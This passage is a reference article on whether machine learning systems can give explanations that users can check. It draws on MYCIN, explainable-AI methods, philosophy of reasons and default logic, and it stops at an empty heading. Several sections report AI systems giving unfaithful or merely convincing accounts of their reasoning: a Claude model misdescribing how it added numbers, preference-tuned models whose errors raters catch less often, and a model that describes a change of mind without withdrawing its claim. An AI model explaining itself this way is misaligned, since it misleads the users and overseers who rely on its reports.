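# Rationally verifiable explanations from machine learning systems

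## What it means to check a machine's reasons

A rationally verifiable explanation gives reasons for a machine's output that the person relying on that output can check for herself. Such explanations matter because machine learning systems now help diagnose patients and score borrowers, and the systems that do this work best are often the hardest to understand. Many also produce reasons in fluent English when asked, but a high rate of correct answers does not show how good those reasons are or whether the user could tell.

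### Programs that learn

In machine learning, a model is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a decision. During training, a procedure written by the developer adjusts the model using many examples until its outputs are right often enough, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes the steps from input to output directly.

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and a unit's signal depends on the weighted signals it receives from the layer before. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), when a network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm changes the weights to improve its performance, and the network gradually develops patterns that nobody specified.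 For example, the early layers of an image model may come to respond to edges and deeper layers to faces. A language model is a network trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Many recent ones write out intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which helps most in mathematics, coding and science.

The developer can print out every weight, but a single weight means almost nothing on its own, and what the network has learned is spread across enormous numbers of them. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's Claude models perform billions of computations for every word they write, and the strategies in those computations "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

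### From printed rules to explainable AI

Programs could explain themselves before this difficulty arose. Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections. It stored its medical knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules supplied by experts. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a command called RULE displayed the rule the program was working on in programming code, until the team realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician.

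*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes a later version of the facility. If MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the rule behind the question. In one example, the organism was already known to be Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had also caught the infection outside hospital, there was strong evidence, rated 0.8 by the rule's author, that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Typing HOW traced any of the known findings to its source, which could be another rule or the physician's answer to an earlier question.

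The trace was accurate by construction because the rule on the screen was the rule the program was running, but it was still unsatisfying as an explanation. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that the program could state them but not justify them. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in developing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but neither fact appeared anywhere in the program. Clancey adds that physicians very often cannot explain the rules they follow either. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, make a similar criticism of early systems in general. They say that a summary of a program's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation, and that the programs themselves proved too brittle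 for real-world complexity.

Learned models handled that complexity much better, but the readable trace disappeared. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, responded with a programme called explainable AI, which became the name of the whole field. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, DARPA conceived the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation. The programme was meant to help end users, such as intelligence analysts who must decide whether to act on a recommendation, get answers to questions like "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" The European Union added legal pressure in 2016 by adopting its General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

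Much of the new work explained a model after the fact, using a simpler model. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe LIME, a popular method of this kind. LIME generates many slight variations of the input in question, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model then serves as the explanation of what the network did on inputs close to the original.

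By the mid-2020s many researchers had become disillusioned with the idea. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with more than forty signatories, make a strong argument against stand-ins. If a stand-in matched everything the original computed, the original would be readable and need no separate explanation. Otherwise the stand-in is wrong somewhere, and the user generally does not know where. Afroogh and colleagues add that developers looking for bugs have benefited more from these tools than the end users DARPA had in mind, and they would rather have experts test a system's outputs than have anyone explain its insides. The argument about stand-ins does not apply to models simple enough to read directly, or to the laborious work of tracing what happens inside a network, which Afroogh and colleagues want to continue.

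Printed explanations have returned with language models. Like MYCIN's answer to WHY, a chain of thought gives steps in plain English that lead to a conclusion. But MYCIN printed the rule it was executing, while nothing in how a language model is built guarantees that the text it writes matches the computation that determines its answer.

### Three questions inside one

"Why did the system say that?" runs together three questions, and a very small system makes it easier to pull them apart. Imagine a lender who approves an applicant if and only if her payment record is clean and, in addition, either her income is high or her debt is low:

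approve = clean record AND (high income OR low debt)

Three yes-or-no tests divide applicants into eight kinds, and the lender approves three of those kinds. One applicant has a modest income, heavy debts and a history of missed payments. She fails all three tests, the lender refuses her, and she asks why.

She may want to know which facts and which steps in the lender's computer produced the refusal. She may want to know whether the reasons the lender offers count in favour of the refusal, and whether they are enough to justify it. Or she may want to know whether she can find out either of these things herself, with the knowledge and time she has. In the toy case all three questions have good answers, because the computer runs the published rule, the rule applied to her file leads to a refusal, and she can confirm both at home. In real systems, one question often has a good answer while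 the others have bad ones.

Samek and Müller describe an image classifier that won a well-known object recognition competition. When researchers worked out which parts of each picture drove its decisions, they found that it recognised horses partly by a copyright watermark that happened to appear on many of the horse photographs in the collection. This finding explains the classifier's output very well, but the watermark is no reason to believe that a picture from outside the collection shows a horse. People who merely used the classifier had little chance of discovering the problem, since the competition's organisers and entrants missed the watermark for years.

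A language model's explanation can correctly justify an answer while misdescribing how the model reached it. Anthropic's researchers traced how one of the Claude models adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one that approximates the sum and another that determines its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. Readers can use that method to confirm the answer, but they can't tell from the explanation that the network computed it differently.

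A user can also easily check an explanation that turns out to be worthless. Suppose the lender had written to the applicant that it refused her because its loan quota for the month had run out, but its published rule contains no quota and its public accounts show that it kept lending all month. She could check the letter in ten minutes and learn that the stated reason neither supported the refusal nor produced it.

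The tetracycline rule is the opposite case. MYCIN did use the rule to produce its advice, and the rule has good medical reasons behind it, but a student who reads only the rule cannot tell it from an arbitrary one.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its justifications, separately from the model's accuracy. They showed raters a question with a model's answer and written justification, and asked whether the answer was right. The score averages the raters' accuracy over four equally weighted groups, made up of right answers and wrong answers, each split by whether a rater had judged them correctly from the answer alone. A rater who approves everything scores 0.5, however good the model is. Later stages of training raised the accuracy of one small open model, Tulu 3.1, by 56 percentage points on grade-school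 word problems but barely changed this score. Among wrong answers that raters had accepted without a justification, tuning the model towards responses people prefer reduced the share they caught after reading one from about 72 per cent to 60 per cent. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have the least checkable justifications.

Most of those raters were language models, so the results call for some caution. Nineteen undergraduates who judged 40 competition problems agreed moderately well with the model raters. The students were right 83.6 per cent of the time without the justification and 80.9 per cent with it, but with about 150 judgments in each condition, that gap could easily be chance. A strong model's few remaining mistakes may also fall on questions where anyone would struggle to spot them, and the four-way split removes only part of that effect. Even so, a model's accuracy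 is not enough to tell how well its users will catch its errors.

### A working definition

An explanation is rationally verifiable for a given user if she can determine whether it supports its conclusion, with the time and resources she has, from evidence and rules that she has independent reasons to accept. We wrote this definition for this reference, and it has no official standing in the field. An explanation that the user can show to be worthless still counts as verifiable, because she was able to check it.

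The definition refers to a given user because one person may be able to follow an explanation that another cannot. Afroogh and colleagues treat opacity as relative to the user too, so a model may be a black box to a physician but legible to the engineer who built it, or the reverse. Clancey had already noticed that an explanation satisfies only when it connects with something the listener knows. In one of his examples, most people stop asking once they hear that tetracycline discolours teeth, although the underlying chemistry could be explained at many deeper levels. But a feeling of having understood cannot be the test, because a false explanation can also satisfy. In Clancey's other example, generations of medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria as eating the glucose, an account that biologists have discredited.

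Independent grounds are reasons for belief that do not ultimately rest on the system's own assurance. When a physician typed HOW and MYCIN traced a finding to her own earlier answer about a laboratory stain, she had such grounds because she had seen the result. When it traced a finding to another rule, she had them only if she knew the medicine or had reason to trust the experts who wrote the rule. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, rewording a justification did not help raters catch errors, and neither did adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence. Raters did better when the justification included outside material, such as a comparison with alternative solutions for mathematics problems or an external fact-check for knowledge questions.

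The refused applicant can establish from the published rule and her own bank statements that her application fails the lender's criteria. Her bank statements don't help her establish that the criteria are sensible because people with missed payments default more often. She would need lending data for that, or a regulator who has examined the data. An explanation can therefore be rationally verifiable for the conclusion that she fails the criteria, yet fall well short for the wider conclusion that the criteria are sensible. MYCIN's users could likewise confirm that a rule applied without learning why it was a good rule.

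The remaining part is the effort that checking takes, which rules out many explanations. Anthropic reports that its researchers need a few hours to understand the circuits they find behind a prompt of only tens of words, and that even then the method captures only a fraction of the computation. A research laboratory can spend that time, but a customer can't, and the stakes are often too small to justify much effort on her part. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a dispute in which an Austrian telephone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The Court held that merely handing over an algorithm is not an adequate explanation. The customer must be able to understand which of her data were used in the decision and how, and it could help to tell her how different data would have changed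 the result. The applicant in the example could be told briefly that a clean record alone would not have got her the loan, but a clean record with either a high income or low debt would have.

The Court also asked for the procedure "actually applied", which goes further than the definition. The definition requires only that the user can settle whether the reasons support the conclusion. The school method for 36 + 59 meets that standard, although it misdescribes what the network does. This hardly matters for a sum, since 95 is right however the machine reached it. But a woman who suspects that the lender refused her because of her postcode needs a faithful explanation, one that names what produced the output. Even a flawless argument that her missed payments justify the refusal would not show whether her postcode caused it.

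## Whether a machine learning system can have reasons

The word "reason" has several meanings, and the refused applicant could be asking for any of them. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief or an action, a wording that *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. If people who have missed payments default more often, the applicant's missed payments are a normative reason to refuse her, even if nobody at the lender noticed them. The philosopher Joseph Raz added that it must be possible for someone to act on such a reason.

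A motivating reason is the consideration on which an agent actually based a belief or action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, the agent takes it to justify what she does, and it guides her in doing it. The agent can be mistaken, as when a human loan officer confuses two files and refuses an applicant because he thinks she once went bankrupt. Her supposed bankruptcy is his motivating reason, but it is not a normative reason, because she never went bankrupt.

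Other facts explain a refusal without being anybody's grounds for it. The officer may have slept badly and been in no mood to make an exception. That helps to explain the refusal, but it was not his ground for refusing her. *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* gives the similar example of someone who misses a lecture because he overslept. If he kept oversleeping, the same fact could become his motivating reason for seeing a doctor. Merely explanatory reasons like these are the third of the three basic kinds that the review *Kinds of Reasons. By Maria Alvarez* attributes to Alvarez, a philosopher of action. Jonathan Dancy cautioned that "motivating" and "normative" only indicate which question we are asking about a reason, so one consideration can be both.

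A cause of an output need not be a reason for it. When a lender's computer refuses an applicant a loan, electric currents in the processor cause the refusal, but nobody could weigh a current for or against lending to her. Even a cause that would make a good reason may not be the agent's reason. If a loan officer reads about her missed payments, loses his temper and knocks coffee over the file, the application might lapse as a result. The missed payments would then have caused the outcome, and could have justified it, but he did not decide to refuse the loan on those grounds. This matters for machine learning because tools such as LIME look for inputs that change the output, so at best they find causes.

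### What the number means

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) raises a difficulty that comes before any question about motives. In its example, a bank's neural network gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550, and the bank declines her mortgage. When she asks why, the bank shows her the roughly 100,000 numbers that describe her, a diagram of the network's ten layers of 128 units each, and the calculation that runs through it. She points to a unit in the middle whose first output is 13,483 and asks what that number has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank can't tell her. It can find her income and her Twitter follows in the input, but it can't explain what the numbers computed from them mean.

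Reasons have content. A reason to refuse Lucie is that something is the case, for instance that she paid her credit card late. Cappelen and Dever argue that if an output has no content, there is nothing to justify, and an intermediate number without content cannot serve as a reason. They look for content outside the network, in its history, rather than concluding that it has none. The bank's network learned by matching the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases, and with other training data the same program might have rated people's political leanings. On this view, the 550 is about credit because of how the network was trained. The content of the 13,483 is harder to account for, because no assessor ever supplied a correct value for that unit.

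Readers can understand a language model's output because it is ordinary English, but they don't know the meaning of the numbers the model computes to produce it. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025), which applies a formal theory of reasons to neural networks, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who said in 2025 that researchers did not yet have "any broad and reliable techniques" for finding beliefs and goals inside AI systems.

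### The argument from how we explain people

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends the idea that machines can have reasons by comparing them with human decision-makers. He argues that brains and deep networks both work through so many simultaneous interactions that even a complete description would give no understanding. Yet we judge human decisions, including high-stakes official ones, from short accounts of what the person believed and wanted. When a city council bans tall buildings, for example, residents want to know the two or three considerations that weighed with most members, and scans of the members' brains would be no use to them. Zerilli concludes that machines that take over a human office should meet the same standard as its human holders, unless some relevant difference calls for another.

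The argument also depends on networks having beliefs and desires in some sense. Zerilli relies on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Someone playing chess against a computer does much better by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win than by tracing its electronics. Zerilli thinks that if the strategy works, we need not ask what beliefs ultimately are. On this view, a network that scores prisoners for parole has two sorts of belief, the details in a prisoner's file and the generalisations it acquired in training, and its desire is to assign a risk score. In his simplified example, one generalisation is that prisoners over 21 whose offence ranks above 8 on a ten-point scale are high risk. Someone who knew this and a couple of similar rules could predict that the network would rate a well-behaved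 first offender, aged 18 and with an offence ranked 7, as low risk.

Zerilli considers such an explanation enough to assess a decision in many cases, because it is short and predicts what the system will do. His clearest example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Once researchers had used LIME to expose this, they could restate the classifier's behaviour as "there is snow, so it is a wolf", which anyone who knows about wolves can see is bad reasoning.

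But prediction is weaker evidence than the argument requires. Zerilli himself considers a risk model that receives a prisoner's age and criminal history, which correlate with race, but not race itself. An explanation that cited race would be misleading about the model, yet he would still call it valuable if it predicted the scores. A prisoner contesting his score needs to know which of these correlated facts the model used, because correcting an error in his criminal history might change the score, while arguing about his race would not.

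Zerilli also supports the comparison with people by saying that supervised learning systems are too simple to have ulterior motives, so we can assume good faith. That is reasonable for a network that only outputs a risk score, but not for a language model that writes its own explanations and was trained to give answers people like. Such training can reward an explanation for sounding convincing even if it is inaccurate.

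### The argument from disagreement

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start instead from the person who has to act on a machine's advice. They hold that someone should often be responsible for a morally serious decision, and that nobody is directly responsible for an act she could not have recognised for what it was. For example, if a woman electrocutes her neighbour by flicking a light switch, and had no way of knowing this would happen, she may be responsible for flicking the switch but not for the electrocution.

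In Baum and colleagues' main case, a personnel manager, Herbert, has read ten leading applications and put a candidate named April in his top three. She has excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and work experience abroad. The hiring system leaves her out. A trustworthy organisation has accredited the system, but Herbert knows that such systems can hide biases. It may have marked April down because she is a Black woman, or because it detected a pattern he missed, that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation he can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he keeps her or drops her. If the system had agreed with him, it would have changed nothing. Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation is either pointless or undermines the responsibility that the human was meant to bear.

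This dilemma is slightly oversimplified, since agreement from an independent source can rightly raise Herbert's confidence. Baum and colleagues also concede in a footnote that track records could settle some disagreements. They reply that the two records may be equally good, and that in hiring it is often hard to tell whether anyone picked the best applicant.

To settle the disagreement, Herbert needs to know which facts the system relied on, whether each counted for or against April, and how much. Knowing what would have changed the result is not enough. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university, and the system would have recommended her without the bribe. The bribe may cancel the value of the Yale degree, count against April's integrity, or both. Herbert, who has low morals in this example, agrees that the degree no longer counts but sees a rich and well-connected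 mother as an asset to the company. He can't tell where he disagrees with the system until he knows how the bribe affected its assessment.

The argument so far shows only that Herbert needs certain considerations, which a well-informed colleague could supply. To attribute these considerations to the system, Baum and colleagues adopt a "functional picture" of motivating reasons. On this picture, a system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output, and the system need not be aware of them. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues later defended the attribution directly in *The Reasons of AI Systems* (2024). They start from the claim that people rely on AI systems because of how well these perform, and argue that a system's own practical reasons can sometimes fittingly explain its outputs. They also answer four objections. Baum and colleagues had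 already linked performance to reasons in 2022, on the grounds that a system that gives good recommendations across a broad range of situations is responding to facts that favour them, not succeeding by luck.

Responding reliably to the right facts isn't clearly the same as having reasons. A turnstile reliably opens when someone pays, because a signal from the coin slot controls it, and payment is a good reason to let a person through. The functional picture therefore implies that turnstiles have reasons, unless it adds another condition.

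One possible requirement for having reasons is the power to do a thing or refrain from it. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt, Schmidt and Steffen 2025), Eva Schmidt cites the philosopher Helen Steward, for whom human action involves this power, and finds it plausible that current AI systems lack it. If they do, this is more of a problem for machine action than for machine judgment, because people can believe something for a reason without choosing to believe it, as when they read their balance on a bank statement. A credit score is more like a belief than an action.

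### Graff's reply

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) responds to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues. Graff divides philosophical accounts of reason explanations into two main families and argues that neither applies to explainable AI.

On causal and dispositional accounts, reasons explain an action through the agent's states or tendencies. Those states must support a normative attitude, in which the agent takes a consideration to count in favour of the action. A loan officer who refuses someone for her missed payments takes them to count in favour of refusing. Graff finds it unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude. In the toy lender's rule, a missed payment switches the output from yes to no, and nothing else in the rule could amount to regarding the switch as justified.

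On interpretative accounts, a reason explanation makes sense of a decision by showing it in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective, rather than by identifying an inner state of that kind. Graff derives two conditions from this. First, whoever gives the explanation must be able to accurately answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker. For a loan officer, these might include why a missed payment matters and whether it would still matter if the applicant had been in hospital that month. Second, the decision-maker must have concerns and beliefs that we can recognise, such as a loan officer's desire for the bank to get its money back. LIME produces a list of inputs with a weight for each, but neither LIME nor the model it is used to explain provides an answer to the question about the hospital.

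Graff concludes that these tools are better described as giving causal explanations. Saying that a model has reasons could give users false expectations and lead them to rely on it too much.

Zerilli could reply that Graff asks for too much, because on Dennett's approach successful prediction is enough to justify attributing an attitude. But the approach also assumes that the agent is rational, and the explanations Zerilli defends fit that assumption poorly. As Babic and colleagues point out, LIME approximates a curve with a straight line, which can match the curve closely near one applicant but not everywhere. Zerilli admits that a belief derived from one decision may therefore contradict the system's beliefs elsewhere.

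### Language models and follow-up questions

Most of this debate concerns classifiers and scoring systems. A language model can answer the question about the hospital, and may well say that a hospital stay would change its recommendation. This weakens one part of Graff's case, because the explanation is no longer limited to a list of weights. However, the answers must also be accurate, and Claude's fluent explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong.

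Good answers also don't settle whether the model has concerns. An assistant may consistently write as though fairness to borrowers matters to it, and a follower of Dennett could count that pattern as a concern. Someone who expects a concern to rest on a state inside the model would want to find that state first, which is the search Chalmers described.

A language model can respond to correction in conversation, which the turnstile cannot do. If it has recommended refusal because of missed payments, it can stop relying on them when the user shows that the bank had mislaid the money. The wolf classifier will go on using snow, whatever anyone tells it, until a developer retrains it. The language model's response looks more like treating a fact as a reason, because the fact's influence depends on whether it still favours the conclusion.

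Uwe Peters identifies another difference between people and machines in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. After people explain a decision, they often regulate themselves so that what they think and do fits the reasons they gave. An officer who tells an applicant that missed payments were the problem will find it awkward to approve a similar applicant the next day, so his explanation becomes a better guide to his conduct than when he gave it. LIME's report on one refusal does not change how the lending model treats the next case. Peters claims only that self-regulation sometimes makes human decisions more transparent, but that is enough to weaken Zerilli's inference from people to machines.

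Language models fall somewhere in between. The words a model writes become part of the input for the words that follow, so an explanation can shape the rest of the conversation. But the next applicant's file will often arrive in a new conversation, which starts without the explanation unless the developer carries it over.

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tested whether a language model stands by its claims, using a standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom. In Brandom's view, a speaker who asserts something commits herself to it, and others may hold her to what follows from it. If it conflicts with something else she accepts, she can lose her entitlement to it and have to revise or withdraw it. In November 2025 Muhammad asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Its answer favoured regulation over a ban, on the grounds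 that adults should be free to choose and that AI companions, despite risks such as dependency, can give lonely people "genuine comfort".

Muhammad then asked the model to reconsider in harsher terms, such as "commodification of intimacy". It accepted that the concerns were serious but kept its conclusion, arguing that we regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Finally, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model agreed that this would contradict the benefits it had claimed and that prohibition would become "more defensible". But it spoke only in conditionals and never said that its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model was better at describing a change of mind than at actually changing its mind.

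That verdict seems harsh, because a careful person asked to assume some evidence would also answer with an "if". It is also weak evidence about other models, since it rests on a single conversation with one model, which only Muhammad assessed. A lender could easily run a stronger test by leading a model to withdraw one of its grounds for refusing applicants, giving it similar applications in fresh conversations, and counting how often the withdrawn ground still affected the result. That would come closer to measuring the self-regulation that Peters finds in people.

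### Justifying the output instead

Babic and colleagues propose to stop looking for a complex model's motivating reasons. In their view, tools like LIME are supposed to provide these reasons but don't. They would instead ask whether an output is justifiable, which they think depends only on normative reasons.

Their model is the American appeals judge. She generally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the stated reasons support the decision. She does not investigate whether a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor privately favours the police. A second example shows that even a perfect explanation of an action can fail to settle whether it was justified. John thinks he may have a disease that spreads through blood, and he donates blood because the service will test it and tell him the result. We know exactly why he did it, but he had no good justification, since he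 could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

Babic and colleagues apply the idea to an algorithm that ranks patients for donated kidneys. Of 100 patients, 50 are White, in their fifties and in poor health, and 50 are Black, in their twenties and in good health. The algorithm ranks all the White patients first. Tom, a Black patient, is 57th. To assess his position, they would consider how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he would live with it, along with moral limits such as a ban on using race. The ranking is very hard to defend on those grounds, and people can judge this without examining how the algorithm works internally.

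They allow, however, that someone might defend even this queue if a fair lottery had produced it, though they think a lottery is ordinarily the wrong way to allocate kidneys. The justification would then depend on how the outcome came about. They make a similar exception in a footnote, where they say that evidence of a bribe to the trial judge would matter on appeal. The process also matters to the applicant who suspects that the lender refused her because of her postcode. Her missed payments may be an excellent reason for refusal, but if the lender overlooks missed payments in other postcodes, it has still treated her unfairly. Babic and colleagues can accommodate these cases because they let a justification draw on the process as well as the outcome. Asking for a justification will therefore sometimes lead back to asking what produced the output.

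### Having reasons and supplying them

Whether missed payments support a refusal does not depend on who mentions them. The applicant can check the point whether it comes from a loan officer, a textbook or a language model with no attitudes. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, a paper on medicine, makes the related point about accountability that it is hard to see why an explanation from the decision-maker should be better than one we find for ourselves. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that explainable AI can provide public justificatory reasons for what an opaque system produces. This is consistent with his doubts about self-regulation, since a system can supply a reason for anyone to examine even if that reason does not bind the system later.

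People subject to automated decisions want reasons of this sort. According to Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, they ask why an outcome is right as well as how the system produced it, and a description of the mechanism does not directly answer the first question. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, warns that the usual arguments for a right to explanation often call for information about reasons that automated systems may be unable to give. Graff's objections make this problem serious if the arguments call for the machine's own motivating reasons, but if they call for normative reasons, the lender can state and defend its criteria itself.

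Herbert may seem to be an exception, because he wants to know what the system detected about April that he had missed. If he is told that strong candidates like her soon leave, he can check the personnel records. If the claim is true, he has a reason to hesitate, even if the system relied on something else. But he might then be wrong about the basis for the system's recommendation, which matters when he decides how much weight to give its next one.

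A user can therefore check a reason without deciding whether the system has reasons in the sense that Graff denies. But a user sometimes needs more than a good reason. An applicant who wants to know whether her postcode led to the refusal must learn which information produced the output, and the functional picture is enough for that. If she wants to predict how the lender will treat her next year, she needs grounds for thinking that it will apply the same criteria again. A person's commitment could provide those grounds, and so could a published rule that she can hold the lender to. If the refusal was wrong, she needs someone who is accountable for it. Muhammad argues that the people and institutions that use the model must keep this responsibility, however well the model explains itself.

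## How reasons are weighed and defeated

Outside mathematics, most reasons support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. A missed payment is a reason to refuse a loan, but another fact about the applicant may outweigh it or show that it should not count. Ordinary logic handles this badly because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. To check such a reason, a user has to know what else bears on the conclusion and how the considerations combine.

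A reason can be defeated without being outweighed. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) gives an example. Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, which gives you a reason to believe it. Rachael then tells you that Eric can't reliably tell birds from other things. This removes your reason, even though Rachael has no idea whether Tweety is a bird and so has given you no reason to believe the opposite. Philosophers often picture reasons as weights on a scale, where the heavier side wins, but that picture doesn't fit this case because there is nothing on the other side.

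The philosopher John Pollock called these two kinds of defeat rebutting and undercutting. A rebutting defeater outweighs a reason by supporting the opposite conclusion more strongly. An undercutting defeater cancels a reason by breaking its connection with the conclusion, as Rachael's remark does. Other considerations can weaken a reason without defeating it. If Rachael had said only that Eric's eyesight is poor, his word would still have counted, but for less.

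### Rules with exceptions

In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty turns these ideas into a logic built from defaults, which are rules such as "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies" that hold unless something interferes. When the facts establish a default's premise, the default applies, and its premise is a reason for its conclusion. Some defaults have priority over others, as the default that penguins don't fly has over the default that birds do.

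To work out what follows, we look for a stable selection of defaults, meaning one that contains every default that passes three tests and no others. The default must apply, its conclusion must not contradict what the facts and the rest of the selection establish, and no higher-ranking default that applies may support a contrary conclusion. Horty also bans circular support, because a default from A to A would otherwise let us conclude A from nothing. To handle cancellation, we only need to add a default whose conclusion is that some other default is excluded.

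The toy lender's published rule allowed no exceptions. Suppose the lender replaces it with four defaults:

1. If the applicant missed a payment, refuse.
2. If her bank caused the missed payment, disregard rule 1.
3. If she has heavy debts, refuse.
4. If she has a high income, approve.

Rule 1 ranks above rule 4, and rule 4 ranks above rule 3.

An applicant has a high income, heavy debts and one missed payment on her file. Rules 1, 3 and 4 all apply. Her income would outweigh her debts, but the missed payment outweighs her income, so the lender rejects her application. A full explanation would give her five things to dispute.

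| Part of the explanation | In her case | How she can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | High income, heavy debts, one missed payment | Send bank statements or a corrected credit file |
| Deciding rule | Rule 1 | Ask for evidence that a single missed payment predicts default |
| Outweighed reason | Her income, under rule 4 | Show that her income is more secure than the lender assumed, and ask for a rule that recognises this |
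| Priority | Rule 1 above rule 4 | Argue that the ranking is wrong, or find similar applicants whom the lender ranked differently |
| Defeaters considered | No sign that her bank was at fault | Supply the missing fact, or propose an exception that the rules lack |

She sends a letter in which her bank admits to mislaying the transfer. Rule 2 now applies and excludes rule 1. Her debts and her income still conflict, but rule 4 has priority over rule 3, so the decision goes in her favour. She could work out by hand that rules 2 and 4 are the only stable selection. Nothing opposes rule 2, so every stable selection includes it and leaves out rule 1. Rule 4 always defeats rule 3, and with both grounds for refusal gone, nothing opposes rule 4.

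The bank's mistake removes a reason to refuse her, but it is not a reason to lend to her. If her income had been low, her debts would have been the only reason left, and the refusal would have stood.

An explanation should include the reasons that were outweighed. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe someone who saves a drowning child and so breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner. Saving the child was right, but the promise still explains why an apology seems due. Similarly, an applicant who learns that her income counted in her favour but was outweighed by a missed payment knows that her prospects will improve once the missed payment no longer counts.

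Horty gives a counterexample to the view, held by several philosophers, that cancelling a reason just means cutting its weight to zero. A captain orders you to do something, a major orders you not to, and a colonel tells you to ignore the major. The captain's order now stands, although it ranks below the major's. But suppose the three are mathematicians ranked by reliability. The least reliable announces a proof of a conjecture, the second announces a disproof, and the most reliable warns that the second is too unreliable to trust. We should then ignore the least reliable mathematician as well.

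The same ambiguity can arise with a loan. If the letter shows that a transfer was mislaid, it cancels one entry on the credit file but doesn't change the applicant's debts. If it instead showed that the credit agency had mixed up two people's files, the lender would also have to discard the agency's figure for her debts. The lender must also decide how strong the letter's evidence has to be. Horty lets a lower-ranking rule cancel a higher-ranking one, whereas Pollock held that a weakly supported consideration can't undo a strongly supported one.

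Sometimes the rules don't determine a decision. If the lender had never ranked income against debts, our applicant's case would have two stable selections, one for approval and one for refusal. A cautious reasoner, who accepts only what every stable selection supports, would conclude neither. The lender would still have to answer the applicant, and an honest lender would explain that the rules allowed either decision.

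Even agreement between the selections can mislead. In another of Horty's examples, your parents each have half a million dollars and you want to put down a deposit on a yacht. Your brother says that your father is leaving his money to him and your mother is leaving hers to you. Your sister says that your mother's money will go to her and your father's to you. You inherit half a million on either account, but the accounts contradict each other and both could be wrong. A lender is in a similar position if two scoring models reject the same applicant on incompatible grounds.

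### Arguments and counterarguments

Argumentation systems do much of the same work but represent reasoning as a debate. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) describes one for designers of self-driving cars. In this system, an argument is a chain of rules leading from accepted facts to a conclusion. One argument attacks another if their conclusions can't both hold, and defeats it unless the attacker has lower priority. A set of arguments is acceptable only if no member defeats another and every outside argument that defeats a member is itself defeated by a member.

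This format suits someone who wants to contest a decision, because it shows which objections the system considered and how it answered them. Yu and Lu think a legal explanation should also give the principle behind the choice, such as putting life before property, and what the law requires, permits and forbids. They advise against relying on statistics alone, which they consider too weak to earn trust in a new technology.

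Yu and Lu's system has no separate way to cancel a reason. In the framework they build on, an attack that cancels a reason succeeds whatever the priorities. They find this groundless in law, where anyone who claims that a rule doesn't apply has to argue for it. They would instead add a higher-ranking rule with the opposite conclusion.

In the loan example this gives the wrong result. The new rule would be "if her bank caused the missed payment, do not refuse", and it would rank above rule 1. Since rule 1 ranks above the rule about debts, the new rule would outrank both. Someone with ruinous debts and hardly any income would then avoid refusal because her bank had caused one missed payment. A better approach is to require good evidence of the bank's mistake and let the mistake cancel only the reason it affects.

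### A robot that answers for its choices

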